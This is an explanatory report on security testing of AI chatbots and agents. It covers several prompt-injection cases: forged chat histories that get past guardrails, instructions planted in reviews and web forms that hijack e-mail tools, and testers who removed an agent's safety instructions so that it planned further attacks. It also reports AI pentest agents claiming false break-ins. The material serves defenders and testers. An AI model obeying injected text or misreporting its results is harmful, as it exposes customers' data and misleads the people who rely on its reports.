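For the other two problems, Kaya and colleagues built prototypes that a small plugin company could afford. The first, UGCBuster, finds customers' writing on a web page so that the plugin can leave it out of the knowledge base. It groups the page's text by position in the page's code and asks a language model which groups contain usernames, dates, ratings and other signs of a comment section. On three pages from each of 10 shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at about $0.05 a page. The trial was small, but the method only has to recognise comment sections, which tend to look alike, rather than attacks.

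The second prototype uses a language model to rewrite each tool's instructions, adding rules such as a fixed list of permitted channels. This reduced attack success by 40–75%. If the largest reduction applied to the highest tool-hijacking success rate in the table, 71%, nearly one attack in five would still work. The paper's reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also noted that nobody had tested either defence against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted to its responses. For the alert tool, code that accepts only one channel would be safer than an instruction asking the model to use only one.

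In October 2024 the researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight affected plugins, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, moved conversations to its server by December and issued stricter prompt templates. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some of its customers' workflows depend on being able to edit messages. That plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six plugins still had the flaw when the paper appeared. Together, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025.

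The researchers also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the danger from customer reviews, and neither had acted. A third plugin was sending its customers' OpenAI keys to every visitor's browser, where anyone could copy one and run up the owner's bill. Its maker only partly fixed the problem, even after a second warning.

The forged-history flaw went unreported for nearly two years, even though security researchers were examining these products. Two of the WordPress plugins in the study already had more than 10 published vulnerabilities each, mostly familiar ones such as SQL injection.

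### Ordinary flaws on chatbot platforms

Larger companies often build their chatbots on a cloud platform such as Google's Dialogflow CX, which lets developers add blocks of their own Python code to a conversation. *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by the data security company Varonis, describes how that feature could expose every chatbot in a customer's project.

All the chatbots in one project ran their code in the same environment, and a program there could overwrite the file that controlled how the code ran. Someone with permission to edit a single chatbot could therefore take over the rest, read customers' conversations as they happened, and make any of the chatbots ask for a password. Varonis carried out this attack in its own test project.

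The flaw was an ordinary failure to isolate programs from each other and did not involve the language model. The attacker needed an employee's editing rights, so a customer couldn't have exploited it by chatting. If the kitchenware shop had used the platform, a temporary worker who could edit a chatbot about opening hours might have gained control of the chatbot that issues refunds.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Google didn't list it in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a company that relies on that catalogue would have missed it. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company knew of no customer whose data had been compromised (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). Varonis knew of no attacks either, but it found that Google's logs didn't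 record the file being overwritten, so a careful attacker might have left little evidence.

Two other flaws in the same product were just as conventional. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-13427* describes one that let outsiders use chatbots their owners had meant to restrict, because the chat window's login check could fail. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes the other, which has a severity of 9.4 out of 10. The import function didn't check the user's permissions, so a logged-in user with certain roles could import a malicious file and possibly take over the whole project. Google has fixed both flaws.

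Ordinary flaws can also expose customers' data through the conversation. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a tester who found a chatbot that a client had put on the internet while it was still under development. The site logged every visitor in as an administrator. The tester spent an hour trying prompt injection, including requests in Spanish, in code and framed as fiction, and the chatbot refused them all.

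Then he asked the chatbot what it could do. It said that it turned users' requests into database queries, and it listed the tables it could read. When he asked for the contents of a customer table, it replied that the table was too large to show in full and offered the first 100 rows, which contained sensitive data about real customers. The client took the site down the same day.

The chatbot was working as designed, so no injection was involved. The fault was in the permissions behind it, which let a public program read every customer's records without any code checking who was asking. Pandya (2024), in *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, reported a similar case two years earlier, in which a chatbot gave him access to a full database and the files on the server. In Black Lantern's case, real customer data reached someone who shouldn't have had it, though he was working for the client.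 It is not known whether anyone else found the site first.

### Instructions in a web form

Two cases from April 2026 are much closer to pure prompt injection. Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details, and an AI agent may later read the entries for the sales team. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers typed instructions into such a form, which anyone could use without logging in, and got Salesforce's Agentforce to e-mail out data about sales leads. Instructions entered in a form connected to Microsoft's Copilot Studio could similarly make an agent send customer data to an attacker's address.

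In the terms used for the kitchenware shop, the form was the source, the e-mail tool was the sink, and the model connected them. The form was supposed to accept free text, and the agent was allowed to send e-mail. The flaw was specific to AI because it depended on the model treating a stranger's text as an instruction. The damage also depended on ordinary permissions, since an agent that can e-mail only its own sales team can't send the data to an outsider.

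*CVE-2026-21520* (2026), Microsoft's entry in the CVE catalogue for its flaw, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that let special characters turn input into a command. The category describes the effect well enough, but the usual remedies for command injection, like those for SQL injection, don't apply to language models.

Accounts differ on whether criminals used these flaws. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the flaws were exploited in practice. But an AI system wrote that entry, which names the security firm Capsule Security as the discoverer. Security Boulevard describes what researchers demonstrated and what attackers could have done. The sounder reading is that researchers proved the leaks were possible, and that there is no good evidence of a theft.

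Both companies have issued fixes. Salesforce now also requires a person to confirm an agent's e-mails by default, according to Claw Times (2026), a secondary report. This is a better remedy than teaching the model to recognise hostile text, because it controls what the agent sends regardless of how the attack is worded, provided that the person reads what they approve. The same report claims that Microsoft's patch didn't fully stop the leak, but this is unconfirmed.

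### From the chatbot's reply to an employee's browser

Lenovo has a customer service chatbot called Lena. In July 2025, researchers from Cybernews, a security news site, sent it a single message of about 400 characters that began with a question about a laptop. The rest of the message led the model to include web code in its answer. As Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) explains, Lenovo's site displayed the answer without removing the code, so the browser ran it.

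The code sent the browser's session cookies to the researchers. A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, and whoever holds a copy can often use the account without a password. The code first ran in the attacker's own browser, which gained the attacker nothing, but Lenovo's server stored the conversation. If the attacker asked for a human, an employee opened the same conversation, and the code ran again in the employee's browser. The attacker could then have entered the support system as that employee and read other customers' chats.

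The attack used a new technique, prompt injection, to get the code into the answer, and one of the oldest flaws on the web, cross-site scripting, to run it. Proper encoding of the answer would have stopped the attack even if the model had followed all the instructions in the message.

Cybernews showed that it could capture cookies but reported no theft of customer data. It also warned that an attacker might run commands on Lenovo's computers and move through its network, but it didn't try either, and a script confined to an employee's browser would need further flaws to do so. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*.

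The security firm Quarkslab describes an audit that began with prompt injection and ended with administrator access. The application did not limit the number of messages, so the testers could send many and study how the model responded. They found that it would display images from addresses in a user's message, then combined the injection with conventional web flaws. A tester who had looked for each flaw separately might have rated them all as minor.

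### Eurostar and the meaning of "vulnerability"

The train operator Eurostar also had a chatbot that displayed web code, and the case started an argument about what counts as a vulnerability. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, examined the chatbot under Eurostar's policy for reporting flaws. Donald published a post about it in December 2025, and *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes the post at length.

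Donald listed four weaknesses, the first of which resembles the flaw in the plugins. The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server each time, and the server signed messages that had passed the guardrail. Signing messages is one of the remedies that Kaya and colleagues recommend, but the server checked the signature on the latest message only. Donald could therefore write something harmless in that message and rewrite the earlier ones as he liked.

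Once past the guardrail, Donald exploited a second weakness, using prompt injection to obtain the model's name and system prompt. The third was that the website displayed the chatbot's answers without removing code, so he could make a script run in his own chat window. The fourth was that the server accepted simple made-up conversation identifiers, when it should have accepted only those it had issued. Donald argued that an attacker might use this to plant a script in another customer's chat, but he didn't test that. His firm said it had not tried to reach other people's conversations or data.

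City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes a Eurostar spokesperson, who replied that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk, and that a login protected all customer data. Donald had similarly conceded that the prompt injection did not expose other users' data.

Donald had reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. When a colleague wrote to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, the head of security suggested that further pressure might look like blackmail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the repairs before publishing, but Donald wrote that he didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

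A critic could object that Donald's list contains hardly any vulnerabilities. On a strict definition, a vulnerability lets an attacker cross a security boundary, for example by reading someone else's data or acting without permission, and the person reporting it should show that this happens. If a chatbot has no tools, a visitor who gets past its guardrail changes only what it says to that visitor. A system prompt need not be secret, and some AI companies, including Anthropic, publish theirs. A script that runs only in the attacker's own browser is a real but minor bug. The odd identifiers may or may not have led to other people's conversations.

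This accurately describes what Donald demonstrated. Nobody lost anything, and headlines about exposed customers went beyond the evidence. The plugin study also supports the point about system prompts, because most of the leaked prompts were close copies of public templates.

The strict definition has a practical weakness, however, because outsiders who test responsibly will often stop just before the step that would prove a flaw. To prove that the identifiers led to other customers' chats, Donald would have had to open another customer's chat. A lack of proof is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Eurostar could have checked for the flaw itself, using a second account set up for testing.

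The definition also has testers judge a flaw by the product as it is on the day of the test. The scripts in Eurostar's and Lenovo's chat windows came from the same mistake. Lenovo's was serious because employees opened the stored conversations, and Eurostar's could have become serious if its staff had done the same. A new feature can make an old flaw more severe without any change to the faulty code, and the plugin study shows how quickly companies can add new features.

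The disagreement is mostly about severity, and a report can avoid it by recording which control failed separately from what an attacker could gain from the failure in the current product. In the kitchenware shop's first version, a forged conversation would count as a failed control that gives an attacker little. After the shop adds a refund tool, the same failure could cost it money, unless the refund program makes its own checks.

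Black Lantern's case shows why both entries are necessary. The chatbot resisted every prompt injection but then disclosed 100 rows of customer data in response to a polite request. A tester who counted only successful injections would have given it a perfect score.

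## How does AI security testing differ from penetration testing?

A penetration tester attacks a system "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By that definition, an ordinary penetration test of the kitchenware shop should include the assistant, because an attacker who wants the shop's money will use whatever works. Testing the assistant is still different, because a language model accepts any text, can answer the same message in different ways, and may change when its provider updates it.

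### An order number and a review

For the first test, the tester opens two customer accounts. She logs in to one and changes the order number in the web address to one that belongs to the other. If the server doesn't check which account owns the order, she sees the other customer's order every time she tries, so one request and its reply are enough proof for her report. A programmer adds the missing check, the tester repeats the request, and the server refuses it. From then on, a program can repeat the request before every release.

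The second test uses a private copy of the shop, in which the e-mail tool still accepts any address the model gives it. The tester posts a kettle review with a hidden instruction to send order details to an outside address, then logs in as an honest customer and asks about the kettle. The first time she asks, nothing happens. She could stop after one attempt with the order number, but if she did so here, she would report that the attack had failed. She asks again in fresh conversations, and in 9 of 50 (an invented figure) the assistant calls the e-mail tool with the outside address.

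The developers put markers around retrieved text and add a line to the system prompt, and the review then works only 1 time in 50. But a reworded review might work as often as the original did before these changes. So the developers also change the e-mail tool to ignore any address from the model and send only to the one on the customer's account. The model may still supply the outside address, but the e-mail can't go there. The tester can confirm this by reading a few lines of code and trying the tool directly.

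| | Changed order number | Planted review |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester attacks | The server's access check | The model and everything its output can set off |
| Possible inputs | Order numbers | Any text |
| Result of repeating the test | The same every time | Varies |
| Finding | One order shown to the wrong customer | A success rate and the effect of the attack |
| Severity depends on | What the orders reveal and who can ask for them | What the tool can do, how often the attack works and how many customers it reaches |
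| Fix | A patch | A lower rate or a removed permission |
| A clean result lasts until | The shop changes the relevant code | The shop changes the prompt, documents or tools, or the provider changes the model |
| Skills | Web security | Web security and experience with language models |

### Why the same test gives different results

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses to predict the next one, so an early difference can determine whether the answer ends in a tool call.

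*Agentic Security* (2026) calculates how these differences add up. The paper is about AI systems that carry out penetration tests, but the argument applies to any agent. If an agent makes *L* sampled decisions, and each has at most a probability *κ* of coming out the same way in two runs, the chance that the two runs match throughout is at most *κ*^*L*. When *κ* is 0.95, that limit is about 60% for 10 decisions and 36% for 20. Lowering the temperature makes each decision more predictable, but the paper argues that having the model make fewer decisions helps far more.

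The results from the tester's software can also vary for the same reason. The paper reports that two customers reran an AI scanner on unchanged code and got a different number of findings. It recommends using ordinary code to merge duplicate findings and set severity from a fixed table, which makes the reports more consistent even though the scanner takes different steps each time.

Some attacks on models work nearly every time and others rarely, so a tester has to repeat an attack to find out how often it works. In the plugin experiments by Kaya and colleagues, some forged messages worked in every run. An article in SC Media, a security trade publication, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that variable output makes it impossible to develop reproducible exploits with standard methods. Conventional software also has intermittent faults, such as those that appear only when two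 requests arrive at almost the same moment.

A company that accepts reports of such attacks has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying outsiders to report AI-specific abuse of its products. An attack in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps out unreliable reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. The planted review worked in 18% of conversations, so it would not have qualified. Yet if 1,000 customers asked about that kettle, that one review would cause the assistant to send about 180 customers' order details to a stranger.

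### Why nobody can test every input

Fuzzing is a well-established penetration testing method in which a program feeds software large numbers of malformed inputs and watches for it to fail. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of an agent called OpenClaw, notes that fuzzing is particularly good at finding memory errors and protocol flaws. But the paper argues that traditional methods assume predictable behaviour, whereas an agent decides what to do by processing natural language.

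The code behind the order page distinguishes only a few cases: the customer's own order, somebody else's, one that doesn't exist, and input that isn't a number. A handful of tests covers them. Reviews are harder to group, because two with the same meaning may have different effects, and the tester can't tell from the model's code which wordings it treats alike.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) traces this difficulty to two properties of AI systems. Models succeed and fail in ways that people don't predict, and their failures are often hard to explain afterwards. Common software flaws, by contrast, tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly configured access rule. Passing a fixed set of tests is therefore weaker evidence of security for an assistant than for an order page. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) describes teams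 whose tests all pass but who are still uneasy about what they have validated.

Attacks in plain language aren't new to penetration testing, though. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* suggests that a wide test could cover how an online service interacts with its contact centre. An attacker might persuade the staff to change a customer's e-mail address, then use the forgotten-password page to take over the account. An assistant that can edit accounts is open to the same trick, and the attacker can try it far more often on the assistant than on a person. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

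### What counts as a finding, and how serious it is

OpenAI's rules divide findings between its ordinary security programme and a new one. The ordinary programme takes reports of someone gaining access to features or data beyond their permissions, and the new one takes reports of hijacked agents. The new programme excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. A tester hired by the kitchenware shop needs a similar agreement about what to report, because the shop may care about a racist joke that OpenAI would not pay a tester for reporting.

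Under the UK government's guidance, a report should explain how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. For an AI system, an attack's success rate is partial evidence of how easy the weakness is to exploit, but it applies only to the wordings that the tester tried. Severity can be judged without a success rate. According to David C, when a model can call tools, the potential damage is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

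By that rule, the planted review is serious as long as the e-mail tool accepts any address, whether the attack worked in 9 conversations or 1. The rule is a better guide than the success rate to what the shop should fix first, because an attacker may find wording that works more often than the tester's. The success rate is more useful for comparing two versions of the assistant under the same attacks.

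Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable flaw as a class and each specific version of the attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Public catalogues already make this distinction, with CWE listing types of weakness and CVE listing particular vulnerabilities. In the shop's report, "reviews can trigger tool calls" would be the main entry, with the successful wordings listed under it. If the developers blocked 40 wordings and changed nothing else, they could close those 40 entries but would have to leave the main one open.

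The researchers also repeat the criticism that AI red teamers often pursue small gains in attack success rate and neglect what the attacks achieve. For example, a jailbreak may score well even if it only extracts information the attacker could have found through a web search.

### How long a clean result lasts

The government guidance recommends regular testing, especially when a team makes major changes to its code, such as adding a new integration. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* advises teams to review the scope of their tests as the architecture, threats or data sensitivity change. A team can follow this advice only if it knows when something has changed.

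A shop that rents a model may not know when the model changes, because the provider can update it under the same name without any change to the shop's own code. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time, which lets the shop test the next version before switching to it. An update can make the assistant safer or less safe. McCauley and colleagues found wide differences between models, so the shop can't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

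The shop also changes the assistant itself when it edits the system prompt, adds a tool or publishes a new batch of reviews. SC Media warns of model drift, in which customers' messages move away from the model's training data, and says this can erode the model's safety training. That description is loose, since new messages don't alter a model that has stopped learning. But last year's tests may not cover what customers type this year, so the article's advice to record a baseline at launch and repeat the hostile tests is still sound.

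The tester should record the model version, system prompt, tools and settings with every result. Otherwise, if an attack that worked in 1 of 50 attempts later works in 6 of 50, nobody will be able to tell what caused the increase. Model updates don't affect access checks written in ordinary code. An order page, for example, will still block unauthorized users after an update, because the model plays no part in that decision.

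### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

The similar names of prompt injection and SQL injection encourage people to compare them, and in both attacks a system treats data as instructions. David C gives the example of an assistant that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling it to approve him for interview. Cross-site scripting involves the same confusion, as do buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites part of a program's memory.

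David C nevertheless considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because programmers can fix that older flaw at the root. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. It peaked around 2010, and after a decade of break-ins, better defaults made it rare on websites. Developers who expect prompt injection to follow the same course will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and a vendor may offer to sell them one. He advises them to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and he is also wary of filters for known hostile phrases.

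He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, like the shop's lookup tool when it could access every order. Programmers can fix a tool like that, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a product that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Research on image recognition supports his pessimism. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for more than a decade with little progress towards a defence. But they also point out that computer security already has flaws without a general fix. These include Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the insecurity of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is too entrenched to replace. The industry manages such flaws by patching particular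 exploits, making attacks harder and layering defences. So even if prompt injection can't be patched, it doesn't necessarily require a wholly new discipline.

Some researchers want AI security testing to be a separate discipline. In Sinha and colleagues' summary, they argue that AI differs in kind from other software, so it needs its own centres for reporting vulnerabilities and its own bug bounties. They also argue that forcing it to follow cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. The planted review partly supports this view, because a tester trained only on flaws like the order number would look for a single faulty line of code that doesn't exist.

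### The case for familiar faults

The opposing view is that AI security testing overlaps with penetration testing, because an injected instruction harms the shop only if something lets the model's output take effect, and that is often a long-known security flaw. For example, Lenovo's site failed to encode the chatbot's answers, and Black Lantern's client let a public program read every customer's records. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists insecure output handling among the threats "beyond conventional security testing", yet describes it as a route to traditional injection attacks.

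In a more dramatic example, testers of a consumer AI agent gained full and lasting control of its backend environment using only the chat window that any customer has. They removed the agent's safety instructions and turned it into a tool for attacking other users of the platform. The agent also planned further attacks for them, which they did not carry out. They described the test in July 2026 on Mondaq, a site for legal and business articles.

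The testers list faults they often find in such products, and most would be familiar from any penetration test. Developers leave keys and tokens where every program on the machine can read them. The agent's cloud account has more rights than it needs, and the agent can run commands unrelated to its job. Safety rules are often only text in a file that the agent can edit. The agent added persistence because its makers had configured it to be resourceful. When one route failed, it tried others, so the testers had to supply very little themselves.

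The testers sell this kind of assessment, and outsiders can't check their account because they don't name the product or its maker. The account is evidence that ordinary chat access can lead to a complete takeover, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. They add that developers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls, and that parts that are each safe can be dangerous together. A tester who examines only the model will miss both possibilities.

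Better permissions can't prevent every kind of damage, however. The assistant has to answer customers, and it can mislead them by repeating a false return address from a review, even when no credential is too broad and all output is properly encoded. The shop can keep reviews out of the knowledge base, or it can measure how often the assistant repeats their false claims and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

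When an assistant has tools, treating its flaws as familiar ones still leads to a better order of testing. Include Security advises testers to assume that a user can reach whatever the model can. A tester who does so can call the refund program directly with another customer's order number, without first spending three days looking for a prompt that works. David C stresses how new the flaw is, but his advice is similar. He wants designers to focus more on using ordinary code to limit what the system can do than on keeping hostile text away from the model. The two sides agree on much of the remedy and disagree mainly about how much time to spend testing the model itself.

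### Does the tester need the model's weights?

SC Media claims that AI red teaming requires access to the model's weights, its training pipeline or "live inference endpoints". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an inference endpoint is an address where software sends text and receives the model's reply. By this account, a shop that rents a commercial model can still have it tested, because access to the endpoint is enough.

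Published tests show that an AI feature can be security tested without access to the model's weights, as long as the tester can send text to the model. The testers described on Mondaq needed only the chat window. Cybernews attacked Lenovo's chatbot by sending it a message, and Kaya and colleagues measured attack success rates on commercial models whose weights the providers keep private.

According to the article, a standard penetration test often uses an isolated copy of the system, but configuration alone can't reproduce a model's behaviour in such a copy. UKHSA does recommend test environments that closely mirror the real one. The shop can do this by having its copy call the same model version with the same instructions, settings and tools, and with similar documents. The tester can then plant reviews without misleading real customers.

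Some questions do require deeper access. A tester needs to see the training data to check whether somebody poisoned it, and usually only the provider can allow that. Open models raise a different problem, because attackers can download them and study the weights. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can't fix the copies already in circulation. A shop that uses an open model should assume that its attackers have practised on the same one.

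The testers on Mondaq started with a chat window and ended with administrator-level control of the agent's environment. This contradicts another SC Media claim, that an AI model has no equivalent of "shell access" (direct control of a computer through typed commands) and that success means manipulating outputs or extracting training data, not gaining system privileges. The claim may be true of a model on its own.

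### Who should do the testing

Testing AI security requires an understanding of linguistics, psychology, data science and machine learning as well as security, according to *AI Red Teaming* (Peterson, 2025), a summary of a panel discussion. Peterson says many successful testers are artists, writers or curious hackers who are good with language. He considers it inadequate and potentially dangerous to give the job to existing security teams, and recommends dedicated ones. Peterson is a marketing lead at TrojAI, which sells AI security, so that recommendation suits the company's business.

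Sinha and colleagues recommend combining the two groups instead. They cite a review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the papers on conventional red teams reported an attack on an AI component. All of the papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation. Published papers may not reflect everyday practice, but teams that worked this way would each miss half of the shop's problems, because a conventional red team would never plant the review and an AI red team would never change the order number.

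The AI red team that Microsoft set up in 2018 developed out of the company's earlier red teaming work. At first, the team looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for inputs that evade older machine-learning models. Microsoft widened the team's work as models gained new abilities and began to handle images and sound.

A small shop needs only one person who can test a web application and has also attacked language models, or two people who have those skills between them. Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in other specialists when the test's goals require them, such as a psychologist if the test covers harm to users' mental health. They also recommend protecting the testers, who may have to read disturbing output.

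### Agreeing the scope

Include Security warns that too few hours of testing leave cases untested and too many bring diminishing returns. Most of the hours should go to the shop's tools and the staff console, which a scope limited to "the chatbot" would leave out.

Sinha and colleagues set out duties for both sides in the rules of engagement. The shop defines its goals, the attackers it worries about and the evidence it wants, and gives the testers reasonable legal protection. The testers stay within the agreed limits and report their findings through the agreed channel. The Mondaq testers also agree on test accounts, the data they may access, forbidden actions, when to stop and how to report urgent findings.

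An AI test needs several more entries in the agreement. The two sides should name the model version, decide how many times to repeat each attack and define what counts as success, such as a call to the e-mail tool with an outside address. The shop pays for every call to the model, including those made by repeated attacks, so the agreement should also set a spending limit. Afterwards, somebody has to delete the planted reviews and any notes the assistant saved because of them.

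Testing may also require suppliers' permission. The UK government's guidance requires explicit consent from any third party whose software the test will review. *How to do penetration tests*, from the UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), tells teams to notify their service providers, but adds that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services usually don't require advance permission for customers to test their own applications. The shop shouldn't assume that its model provider has the same policy. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith security research. A tester who sends hundreds of hostile prompts through the shop's account could break the provider's rules and get the account suspended, so the shop should check those rules and ask for written permission if they are unclear.

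The agreement should also define "fixed" for each kind of finding. For the order number, the tester only needs to see one request refused and review the new check. For the e-mail tool, the tester should confirm in the code that the tool ignores any address the model supplies. If the shop keeps reviews in the knowledge base, the retest should include reviews with new wording as well as the original ones, because the developers may have tuned the system prompt to the reviews they had already seen.

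## What do automated red-teaming platforms do?

An automated red-teaming platform is software that generates attacks on an AI system, runs them, grades the responses and reports the failures. Doing this by hand takes many conversations. The kitchenware shop's tester held 50 to measure one planted review. The finished assistant has 28 paths from source to sink, so testing three wordings on each path, with 50 conversations per wording, would take 4,200 conversations, and she would have to start again after the next model update. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft had so many new AI products that fully manual testing became impractical, so its AI red team built a tool called PyRIT.

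### Two products with similar names

Vendors use similar names for two different products. One attacks AI systems, such as the shop's assistant. The other is an AI agent that runs penetration tests on ordinary systems, such as the shop's web server. An AI penetration tester might find that the order page shows order 1041 to anyone who requests it, but it would probably never post a kettle review containing malicious instructions to hijack the assistant.

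AI penetration testers can also report break-ins that didn't happen. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran 13 open-source ones against deliberately vulnerable test systems, each containing a secret string, or "flag", that proves a break-in. Eight of the 13 reported a false flag at least once, and switching to other leading models didn't fix this. On a task that required combining several flaws, only about 17% of the runs succeeded. Two general-purpose coding agents, given minimal instructions, outscored most of the specialised tools.

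### A run from start to finish

An automated red-teaming platform typically involves three models. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes an attacker model that writes hostile prompts, a target that receives them, and a grader that decides whether each attack succeeded.

The tester starts by connecting the platform to the target. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the open-source tool supports more than 30 kinds of target, including a web address that accepts messages, a model hosted by a provider, and a browser that the software operates as a customer would. She connects to the private copy of the shop, because if she tested only the rented model, she would leave out the shop's system prompt, knowledge base and tools, and would learn mostly about the provider's product. She also checks the address, because the scanner runs on her own machine and can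 attack any system that machine can reach, according to Promptfoo's *Getting started*.

Next, she describes who uses the assistant, which tools it has and what it must never do. In Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, this description goes in a field called "purpose". The attacker model uses it to write attacks that suit the product, and the grader uses it to judge the assistant's responses. If she leaves out the 30-day limit on refunds, the attacks may never include a request for a late refund, and the grader may pass a response that grants one.

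She then chooses risk categories. Promptfoo's list ranges from chemical weapons to endorsing a competitor, and much of it has little to do with selling kettles. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that a banking chatbot, for example, needs attacks about banking. Otherwise its attack success rate can be misleading. The tester picks 12 categories, including access to other customers' data, poisoned documents, poisoned memory and unauthorised promises. She also writes a custom rule about refunds, because no standard category contains the shop's own policy.

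For each category, the platform generates attack goals, such as getting the delivery address from somebody else's order. Promptfoo generates five tests per category by default, so her 12 categories produce 60 tests. These cover only a small part of what customers could type, but she can raise the number for the categories that matter most.

The platform may attempt each goal by sending a plain request, rewriting the request in another form, or having an attacker model pursue the goal over a whole conversation. If it tries each of 60 goals once with a plain request and once with an attacker model limited to 10 messages per goal, the assistant receives up to 660 messages.

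In multi-turn tests, several of Promptfoo's attackers resend the full conversation history with each new message by default, according to Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*. If a shop keeps the conversation on its own server, the tester has to switch to the setting for stateful targets.

The grader marks each response as a pass or a fail. Promptfoo lets the tester add instructions that override its standard criteria, and examples of answers that should pass or fail. She might specify that an answer explaining the returns policy passes and one promising a refund after 60 days fails. Graders make mistakes, so she checks a sample of the results herself.

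Platforms then have to turn failures into findings that a developer can act on. Promptfoo's report gives the type of vulnerability, its severity, the form of the attack and steps to reduce the risk. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, prints a grid with test cases as rows and attack methods as columns. A case that fails under every method probably points to a missing restriction in the software, while one that fails under a single method may depend on a particular wording. Totals by category are less informative because they depend on how the tool sorts the failures. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same results look different under different classification schemes.

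Finally, the tester saves the attacks that worked in a collection, called a regression suite, and reruns them after each change, as Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends. Promptfoo has one command that reruns saved attacks and another that also generates new ones. She needs both because a retest should include new wordings. She can also label each run with the version of the shop's code.

### The loop, its stopping rule and its budget

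The core of such a platform is a short loop:

```
for each goal:
    history = empty
    queries = 0
    result  = "no success within budget"

    while queries < budget:
        attempt  = attacker(goal, purpose, history)
        response = target(attempt)       # reply and any tool calls
        queries  = queries + 1
        verdict  = grader(goal, purpose, response)
        add attempt, response and verdict to history

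        if verdict == "success":
            result = "finding"
            leave the while loop

    save goal, result and history
```

The loop stops working on a goal when the grader reports a success or the attacker uses up its query budget. Promptfoo describes the same two stopping conditions. Each pass needs one call to the attacker model, one to the grader and at least one to the assistant. With 60 goals and a budget of 10 queries per goal, the shop could pay for 1,800 calls, or more if the assistant makes extra calls to use its tools.

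Stopping at the first success saves money but shows only that an attack can work, not how often it does. The planted review worked in 18% of conversations. If the loop tried it in up to 10 fresh conversations and stopped at the first success, it would record a finding with probability 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%. The 86% is the success rate per goal, while the 18% is the rate per attempt. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the maximum number of attempts per goal. Testers can set Promptfoo's multi-turn attackers to continue after a success, at extra cost.

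*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes further ways that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) saves queries. The tool first asks the target about its capabilities. If the target seems to have no document search, for instance, A.I.G sends at most one light probe for attacks through documents. It begins with mild requests and moves to more aggressive ones only after a refusal. It also reports the total number of exchanges as a measure of cost.

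Those savings depend on the target describing itself accurately. If an assistant doesn't mention its refund tool, the platform might probe that tool only once. The shop's tester knows which tools exist, so she can check that the platform attacked all of them.

### Where the attacks come from

Using a fixed library of attacks takes the fewest resources, since a platform needs no attacker model to send them. The open-source scanner garak has a collection of "probes", each testing for one kind of failure, and a run may send thousands of prompts. A.I.G includes 16 datasets with about 7,200 harmful prompts. Fixed libraries are useful for comparing two models because a platform can send exactly the same prompts again later.

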